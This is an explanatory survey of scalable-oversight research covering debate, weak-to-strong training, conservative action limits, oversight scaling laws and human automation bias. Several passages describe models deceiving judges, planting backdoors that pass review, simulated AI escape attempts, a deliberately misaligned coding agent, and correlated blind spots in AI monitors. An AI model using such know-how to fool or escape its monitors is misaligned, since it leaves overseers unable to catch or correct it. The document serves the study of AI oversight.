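The simplest method is to let a person question the AI. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested this method with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys of two existing tests instead of experts.

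One test consisted of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other asked about short stories of around 5,000 words and allowed five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story, so participants had to get information from the model. Five people took each test and answered 100 questions. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better unaided than the other four, and better than the model. With the model's help, the rest scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. The model often made mistakes, but nobody had told it to mislead participants.

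There is reason to doubt that people caught the model's mistakes by cross-examining it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the participants' improvement could have come from a much simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

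Some arithmetic shows how well this can work. Suppose a person is certain of the answers to 30 per cent of the questions, and the model gets 65 per cent right whatever the question. The two together will score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.755

or about 10 points more than the model, although the person never judged a single one of its answers. If the model improves to 95 per cent, the same strategy adds only 1.5 points, and if the model knows everything the person knows, it adds nothing. An overseer who relied on this strategy would stop being useful as the model improved.

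Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that supports the same conclusion. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Assistants for judging other assistants

If a person can't judge the work alone, other AI systems might help. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a systematic version of this in 2018, called recursive reward modelling. It builds on the reward models that developers already use to imitate human ratings:

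1. People rate work they can judge unaided, such as explanations of short pieces of code.
2. A reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers use its scores to train an assistant that explains code well.
3. With this assistant's help, people rate something harder, such as a search for security holes in a whole program.
4. Those ratings train a second reward model and a better assistant, which helps people judge the next, still harder task.

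No one ever has to judge the hardest work unaided. But the scheme assumes that people can always judge each new task with help from the previous stage, and that mistakes don't build up from one stage to the next.

There is some evidence for a single stage of this. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write criticisms of summaries, and found that the criticisms helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. People had planted some of the flaws to mislead readers, so the researchers knew those flaws were there.

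A criticism is most useful when the overseer can confirm it. After OpenAI released manuscripts, Information Age asked ChatGPT, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, about the results. It called at least one of the high-profile ones "a serious hallucination". It might have found a real mistake or failed to follow a correct proof, and a reader who can't judge the proof can't tell which. If it had pointed to a particular line with a wrong sign, any competent mathematician could have checked it.

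### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 to get such criticisms by having two AI systems debate. The systems defend different answers to the same question, taking turns to make short statements and trying to expose each other's mistakes. A person, or a weaker AI, then decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend against a capable opponent than to expose.

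Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. To see the idea, suppose the judge must decide whether Black can force a win from some position in checkers within ten moves, counting both players' moves. If each player always has eight moves to choose from, there are 8¹⁰ possible lines of play, or about a billion, which is too many for the judge to check. So the debater who says yes plays Black, and the debater who says no plays White. If Black can force a win, a perfect player will do so whatever White tries, and otherwise a perfect White will prevent it. The judge therefore needs to follow only the one game they play and see whether Black won.

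In the general result, a judge with limited time who sees a single proposed answer, with no opponent to criticise it, can settle the problems in the class NP. These are problems like Sudoku, for which a correct answer comes with evidence the judge can check quickly. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains all the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

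The result assumes that each debater always finds the best move and that the judge makes no mistakes when looking at the final board. If the debaters are very good but not perfect, the honest one may be right and still not find the winning reply.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, drew on experiments with human debaters to describe how a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into 100 smaller claims, all hard to check. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, so at least one of the 100 must be false, but he can't work out which. If the rules make him choose one to attack, he will probably choose a true one and lose. To the judge, this looks just like a debate in which Alice is right and Bob is making excuses.

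*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

Bob can now express doubt without being able to say which claim is false. He might give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99 per cent. If they are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, its probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so Alice has not established it. To win, she has to show that one of Bob's numbers is badly wrong. But 99 per cent is nearly right for the true claims, and drawing attention to the false one would ruin her own argument.

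If Alice were honest and all 100 claims were true, but Bob couldn't verify them any better than before, he might give the same probabilities, and her correct conclusion would also come out at 37 per cent. The theory therefore needs a stability assumption, which is roughly that an honest argument exists whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims are slightly off. According to the summary in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win under such assumptions with computing resources comparable to a dishonest opponent's.

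An argument that rests on several separate lines of evidence may well be stable, because a small doubt about any one of them need not change the conclusion, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential may not be. Nobody has shown that stable arguments usually exist for the questions overseers most want to ask, such as whether an agent's plan is safe.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* raises the separate problem that a debater could follow the rules and tell the truth while still pursuing a hidden aim, for example by disclosing private information in the transcript. This would cause harm even though the judge would choose the right answer.

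### Experiments with judges

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debate between language models could help judges answer questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. The researchers knew the right answers and had one debater argue for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, so every debate included a deliberate attempt to mislead. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it. Judges that were weaker language models were right 76 per cent of the time with debate and 48 per cent without it.

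Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to persuade the judge and argues for the wrong answer half the time. Stronger advisers persuaded judges more often, and so made them less accurate. This is a reason to prefer debate to trusting a single capable system, at least when that system may be dishonest.

Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broader study with weaker language models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the adviser's side at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading questions where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks where everyone had the same information. As in the earlier study, the researchers knew the right answers and assigned some models to argue for wrong ones.

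Much of the improvement that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge hadn't seen. Such quoting would help someone overseeing an agent that has read a thousand files, since a second agent could quote the relevant ones. The improvement is weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, as was true of many mathematicians in October 2026.

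### A model that is usually right

An adviser who is wrong half the time is useful for research, but real overseers mostly deal with systems they know are right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation and were concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A judge who expects the model to be right may read its arguments less critically.

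In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two options each. They could talk to a 2023 version of GPT-4, which got 75 per cent of the questions right, and they knew it was usually but not always correct. Half first had to read the model's arguments for both answers. The model gave its honest best guess and nobody had trained it to deceive, but anyone who read both arguments read one for a wrong answer. The researchers knew which answers were correct.

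Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but produced no overall advantage. This could happen if the extra doubt also led people to reject correct answers. If the model is right three times out of four, a loss of 3 points on its correct answers would cancel a gain of 9 points on its mistakes. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the stakes. It achieves nothing for trivia questions, but an overseer looking for a rare and disastrous mistake might accept some false alarms.

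In the second study, participants received long answers from the same model and could research them online. Half also received the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This suggests that access to a search engine may not be enough to make people independent of the model. Besides confirmation bias, human judges also get tired and tend to trust machines too readily.

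These participants lacked specialist knowledge, and the model was several generations behind current ones. A trained reviewer would presumably do better on subjects she knows, but her knowledge would make her less like the weaker overseer the experiment studied.

### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

All the methods so far rely on a judge who gets the answer right. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked in 2023 what happens if the judge's mistakes become part of the training data. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model takes the place of the human overseer and labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly. The researchers train a stronger model on those labels, then test it against the true answers. They also train a copy of the strong model on the true answers and use its score as the ceiling, an estimate of how well the strong model could have done.

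They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80 per cent, and the strong model scores 70 per cent after training on the weak model's labels. The strong model has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half of the gap. A value of 0 would mean the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a value of 1 would mean the weak model's mistakes did not lower the strong model's score.

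A student model can outperform its weaker teacher because it has already learned a lot about the task in earlier training. The teacher's labels mostly show which task the developers mean, and if the errors in them follow no pattern, the task may be easier to learn than the errors are to memorise. With an added loss term that encouraged the student to keep its own answer when it disagreed with a label, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, although its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. It recovered much less of its full ability when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

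People's mistakes follow patterns. If reviewers consistently prefer long, confident answers, a strong model can learn that preference as part of the task, just as a model in Marks's example might learn to get the thumbs-up button pressed. A sufficiently capable model may predict its overseers' mistakes better than they can.

The strong models in these experiments were not trying to mislead anyone, and a model with a reason to hide correct answers might respond differently. Overseers also can't compute the performance gap recovered on unsolved problems, where it would be most useful, because measuring the ceiling requires the true answers. Researchers can use it to compare training methods on solved problems, in the hope that the best methods will also work on unsolved ones.

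### Limiting actions

An overseer often has to decide whether to allow an agent's next action when there is no finished work to judge yet. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way for several weak overseers to make that decision together, with a mathematical guarantee about how often harm occurs.

At each step the agent proposes some actions and gives each a utility score, U, for how useful it considers them. One option is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Each overseer, which could be a small language model or a simple rule, scores every option too. If qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is the baseline, the penalty for the action is

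Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + … + |qₙ(a) − qₙ(a₀)|

The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. An action gets a large penalty if their scores for it differ a lot from their scores for the baseline. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λΔ(a)

where λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose a coding agent can make a small repair, with a utility of 5 and a penalty of 1, or rewrite a whole module, with a utility of 8 and a penalty of 4. Asking a person has a utility and a penalty of 0. When λ is 0.5, the repair scores 4.5 and the rewrite 6, so the agent rewrites the module. When λ is 2, they score 3 and 0, and it makes the repair. When λ is 6, both scores are negative and it asks a person.

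Nobody has to guess the right λ, because the system adjusts it after every action:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η is a step size. With α at 5 per cent and η at 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. It takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the rise in λ from one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below one in 20. The guarantee holds however often dangerous situations arise, even if an adversary chooses them. But it requires that a large enough λ makes the system safe, which will not be true if the baseline itself does harm.

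Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, with a strong agent they had deliberately made misaligned. The weaker overseers constrained it, and the rate of violations closely matched the chosen target. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that records players' unethical choices, the method substantially reduced violations while the agent still scored well. In both cases the researchers could tell whether each action counted as a violation.

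These experiments are closer than most to the case people worry about, because the strong system worked against its overseers over many decisions. The method also requires less of overseers than debate does, because they don't have to identify the correct answer. But at least one overseer has to score a harmful action differently from the baseline. Otherwise the action's penalty is zero, and no value of λ will stop it.

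The guarantee also covers only the average rate of harmful actions. A target of 5 per cent allows about 50 harmful actions in 1,000, which might be tolerable for clumsy code that a programmer can reverse, but not for deleted medical records. And the adjustment needs a value of ℓ after every action. If an agent plants a security hole that nobody discovers for a year, the system will record the action as harmless and lower λ.

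## How fast does oversight weaken as the capability gap grows?

Most experiments on scalable oversight pair a few weaker overseers with a few stronger systems. They can show that an overseer succeeded with a particular system, but not how much its chance of success would fall if that system improved. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how that chance depends on the capability gap, the difference in ability between a system and its overseer.

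"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an adversary, called the Houdini, that tries to get past it. The paper has 14 language models play both roles against one another in four games, then uses the results to estimate how well oversight would work with wider capability gaps and with chains of several overseers.

### Elo ratings

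The estimates use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. A rating means nothing by itself, because only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the adversary's rating is higher than the overseer's by some gap, the overseer's chance of winning is

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

This gives 50 per cent when the gap is 0, 24 per cent at 200, 9 per cent at 400 and 1 per cent at 800. Every 400 points added to the gap divides the overseer's odds by ten. If the overseer is 200 points ahead, the gap is −200 and the chance is 76 per cent.

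*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a paper about how AI agents use extra computing power, describes 400 points as what a player gains from making ten times as many independent attempts. Suppose two equally good players attempt the same task, one ten times and the other once, and the best attempt wins. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the player with ten attempts wins 10 times out of 11, or 91 per cent of the time.

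Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings for every game, one as overseer and one as adversary, and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

### From general ability to skill at oversight

A model with a higher general rating isn't always better at a given game. Engels and colleagues propose a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't really play, so small improvements make no difference. Above a second level, g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can. Between the two plateaus, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

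game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here g is the model's general ability, E₁ is the game rating on the lower plateau, and the slope α is the number of rating points the model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

The researchers checked this curve on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose. They asked models to write programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed all three parts of the curve. The weakest models' programs played badly, while the strongest models had found the winning strategy, so their programs could not improve further.

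The effect of a capability gap on oversight depends on each side's slope, which is how much its skill at the oversight game rises with each point of general ability. Suppose an overseer and an adversary are evenly matched in some game, and both then gain 200 points of general ability, so the gap between them stays the same. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the adversary's is 0, the overseer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 76 per cent. If the slopes are reversed, it falls to 24 per cent. Because the slopes vary with the kind of oversight, so does the rate at which oversight weakens as the gap grows.

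### The four games

In the game Mafia, one of six players is secretly the Mafia, and the other five are villagers, who act as the overseers. Each night the Mafia eliminates someone, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote a player out. Models with more general ability were better in both roles, but ratings rose faster for villagers than for the Mafia, so extra ability helped detection more than deception.

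In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the two debaters are the adversaries. On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed level. Two other sets gave similar results, but on a fourth neither side's rating changed much.

The results looked worse for overseers in the Backdoor Code game. The adversary alters a working program so that it still passes its usual tests but gives a wrong answer to one input of the adversary's choice. The overseer reads the program and decides whether someone has tampered with it. Even the strongest adversaries won only about half the time against the weakest overseers. But adversaries' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while overseers' ratings barely rose.

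Wargames is a role-playing exercise about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI that tries to escape, another plays the system that monitors it, and a third narrates what happens over five simulated months and decides whether the AI escapes. More capable models were better at monitoring but not at escaping, perhaps because all the models tried similar strategies.

Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the adversary does.

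### Nested oversight

If the gap is too wide for one overseer, developers could try to cross it in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the system people want to use. Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling has the same structure. Engels and colleagues count the chain as a failure if any step fails, so they calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step.

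An invented example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an adversary of equal general ability, and both slopes are 1. The system people want to use is 400 points more capable than the first trusted model. In a single step, the capability gap cancels the whole advantage. With two steps, each gap is 200 points, so the overseer keeps a 200-point lead each time.

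| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Overseer's remaining lead | Chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

Each extra step makes the others easier but adds another chance to fail. The overseer's lead never exceeds the original 400 points, so even a tiny step fails about 9 per cent of the time, and a long enough chain will almost certainly fail at some step.

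Without the initial advantage, nesting lowers the chance of success from 9 per cent with one step to 6 per cent with two (24 per cent of 24 per cent). Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when both slopes are 1 and neither side has an advantage at equal ability. When the game favours the overseer very heavily, the best number of steps approaches one step per 174 points of the gap.

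They applied the same calculation to the four games, using the best number of steps for each:

| Game | Whose rating rises faster with general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer's | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer's | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Adversary's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer's | 9.4% |

Debate does much better than the rest only because its judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing, so an estimate of 51.7 per cent means that oversight has almost stopped working. In Mafia and Wargames, extra ability helps the overseer more, but the estimates are still low because the first overseer starts too far behind. The researchers' online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts success close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, although in the later version of the paper Debate levels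 off at about 50 per cent.

### How much the games resemble real supervision

The adversaries in these games misbehaved because they were instructed to. A model that had acquired a harmful aim in training might be more persistent or better at hiding it, and Engels and colleagues suggest training models to be adversarial as a more realistic test. They also point out that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person, and that a model that can describe an escape may not be able to carry one out. The narrator in Wargames relied on stock material, and a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, who shares her name with a character on a chatbot website, appeared in 12 per cent of the transcripts.

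Other simplifications make the overseer look better. In Backdoor Code, every program the overseer reads contains a backdoor, and the overseer isn't penalized for suspecting harmless code. An overseer that flagged everything would never miss a backdoor, but it would be useless in a real company.

Real overseers can also read a model's activations, restrict its actions or retrain it, which the games don't allow. The system they supervise might not be trying to deceive them, whereas all of these games include an adversary.

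The nested estimates are probably weakest in how they connect one step to the next. They assume that a model which loses to its overseer can then serve as a trusted overseer itself, but all four games cover only a single step. Catching the Mafia player in one game doesn't make that model honest in the next. Developers would need to correct the model and confirm that the correction worked, which none of the games tests.

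### Using one number for ability

Chatbot Arena ratings depend on which answers people like, and people may prefer a friendly or well-formatted answer to a more intelligent one. Engels and colleagues suspect this explains why some of the weaker models did not fit the expected curve in the counting game.

Researchers often assume that a single number can represent ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper, also gives each adviser and judge one capability score and assumes that accuracy always rises with it. This simplification makes the mathematics manageable, and *When Agents Slow Down* offers a good reason to use Elo in particular. An Elo difference keeps the same meaning as an agent uses more computing power, while raw scores on many open-ended tasks do not. That supports using Elo to compare players within one game, but it doesn't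 show that a rating based on how popular a chatbot's answers are can predict skill at finding a backdoor.

Elo also gives a player the same rating against every opponent, so it can't represent rock-paper-scissors patterns, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. An Elo model of oversight therefore can't represent an overseer that is good at catching most systems but bad at catching those that think like it.

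### Shared mistakes

There is evidence that AI judges do have this weakness. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

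Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would choose the same answer if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right 49 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong answer 3 per cent of the time, so their chance agreement is 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent of the questions, they are 24 points above chance out of a possible 48, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The score is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

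Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, as correct. It marked only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although Llama scored higher than the smaller Qwen on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 per cent to 41. The preference wasn't limited to models from the same family, and every judge still showed it after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

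Similarity also matters when a weak model trains a stronger one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model gained more when its teacher made different mistakes from its own. The student correctly answered 42.2 per cent of the questions that its teacher got right but a copy of the strong model trained on the true answers got wrong. A student can therefore learn facts from a weaker teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues used the accuracy of a strong model trained on the true answers as the ceiling in their weak-to-strong experiments, and that ceiling may be too low.

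The most worrying result for nested oversight is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with those in its group from other developers. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. If three overseers each miss a tenth of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous action in 1,000 will get past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten will.

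These are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and the models are now old. Goel and colleagues say that establishing the cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. But a company that built a chain of overseers from its own successive models would probably be using models that are very similar to each other.

The effect of shared mistakes on the calculation for nested oversight depends on who shares them. If an overseer shares a blind spot with the system it is checking, it is less likely to succeed at that step. If success at one step only makes success at the next more likely, the whole chain is more likely to succeed than multiplying the separate chances would imply. In the two-step example, the chance would rise from 58 per cent to 76 per cent if the steps always succeeded or failed together. Engels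 and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could either lessen or worsen errors.

### From a gap to a risk

The results are estimates of how often an overseer will succeed, given the slopes and starting ratings for a form of oversight and the size of the gap. They are not forecasts for any deployed system. The 14 models had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates for a gap of 400 come from extending the fitted lines beyond anything the researchers tested. These estimates also assume that neither side reaches a plateau.

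Backdoor Code shows how that could go wrong. Stronger adversaries won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors written by more capable models were no more likely to fool the overseer. Once adversaries can nearly always write a working backdoor, they won't be able to improve this way any further, and the estimate of 10 per cent could be too low. But if they also learn to hide their backdoors better, it could be too high.

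Engels and colleagues want AI oversight to meet numerical standards like those for other dangerous technologies. American nuclear reactors, for instance, must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Under the Elo formula, an overseer would need a 1,600-point lead to fail only once in 10,000 games.

Even a low failure rate adds up if the test recurs. If any failure means a permanent loss of control, a 1 per cent risk each month reduces the chance of still having control to half after 69 months. A 10 per cent risk does so in less than seven months. This calculation is too pessimistic if people can recover from a failure. Overman and Bayati, for example, designed their method to tolerate some harmful actions and become more cautious after each one.

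These calculations don't estimate how quickly the gap itself will grow. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race in which AI does research on both its own capabilities and oversight. In one example, the share of effort devoted to oversight rises from 90 per cent when capability reaches 100 to 99 per cent when it reaches 10,000. Capability no longer grows explosively, but oversight still grows only about tenfold while capability grows a hundredfold. Oversight falls behind because each advance in it makes the next one much harder. The numbers are hypothetical, and the paper calls its use of the ratio of oversight to capability "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment". It recommends measuring how much extra labour speeds up oversight research and how quickly that research gets harder, as well as its funding.

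## Do human supervisors notice problems and act on them?

Many oversight methods leave a decision to a person. In Overman and Bayati's scheme, for example, a coding agent that has become cautious enough stops and asks someone. This helps only if the person reads the question properly and can tell a harmful action from a harmless one. People have supervised machines in factories and cockpits for decades, and psychologists knew before language models existed that the job gets harder as the machines improve.

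### The ironies of automation

Engineers automate a plant because human operators are slow and make mistakes. They then leave an operator in the control room to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes both tasks harder.

Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing changes. Managers can make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

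Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use. An operator who has only watched for years may no longer be able to adjust a process with a few smooth actions, and may instead overshoot and have to correct himself. He also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but nobody has that long in an emergency. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills.

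Bainbridge also described what researchers now call the capability gap. A company installs a computer because it considers more factors than the operator and decides faster. The operator therefore can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) applies this concern to software that makes or recommends decisions. Its "control problem" is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent, rely on it too much or hesitate to contradict it.

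A better machine can still be safer overall, even if its supervisor pays less attention. Suppose a system gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong and an alert supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 1 decision in 100 goes wrong. A better system errs once in 10,000 decisions and its bored supervisor catches only 10 per cent of the errors, so about 1 decision in 11,000 goes wrong. The supervisor's inattention still matters if the remaining errors are the catastrophic ones, or if the system is trying to do something without her noticing.

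### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 to about 46 per cent, so expertise gave them partial protection.

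Linda Skitka and colleagues tested two remedies in 2000. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions (commission errors) but no less likely to miss problems (omission errors). Adding a second person didn't help, as pairs were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error.

Changing the interface has worked better. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by making them decide for themselves first. People relied on wrong suggestions less than when the system only explained its reasoning. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them.

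### Approving an agent's actions

An agent makes the supervisor's task much larger. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, two of which are harmful. Reviewing one day's actions at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours. The company would need eleven full-time reviewers, and at least nine of them would see nothing harmful all day.

Real products usually ask for approval of only some actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this sort of habitual approval to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

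A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only one request in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests. To find out whether reviewers are reading the requests, someone has to insert one that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If the reviewers in the invented example caught 13.6 per cent of harmful actions, they would miss both of the day's harmful actions on about three days out of four.

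Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. People refused 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

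The company was testing its own product, which it made the default for many users that August, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. A developer might read more carefully when a command could delete her own work, but she would also be busy with that work. Users' settings also suggest little interest in reviewing commands. About half of active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

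Users seem to engage more with a few meaningful decisions than with a stream of small ones. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for individual requests. Some users who reject a plan presumably just want a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Experienced users supervise differently from beginners. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent but had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went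 wrong.

That is a reasonable reading, but the reasons for the interruptions weaken it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). They were mostly steering the agent towards a useful result. Someone who interrupts because the agent has misunderstood the task may still not notice that it has copied a password into a public file. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify the interruptions, and the data come from a single company's product.

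### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues examined what happened in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product.

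By April 2026 the developers had reached the target, and the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Review had changed as well:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

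The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

The percentages understate the growth in code that no human reviews. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there are now 310, and the number without human review has risen from 11 to about 99, nine times as many. Reviewers wrote comments on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39, but couldn't keep up with the increase in volume.

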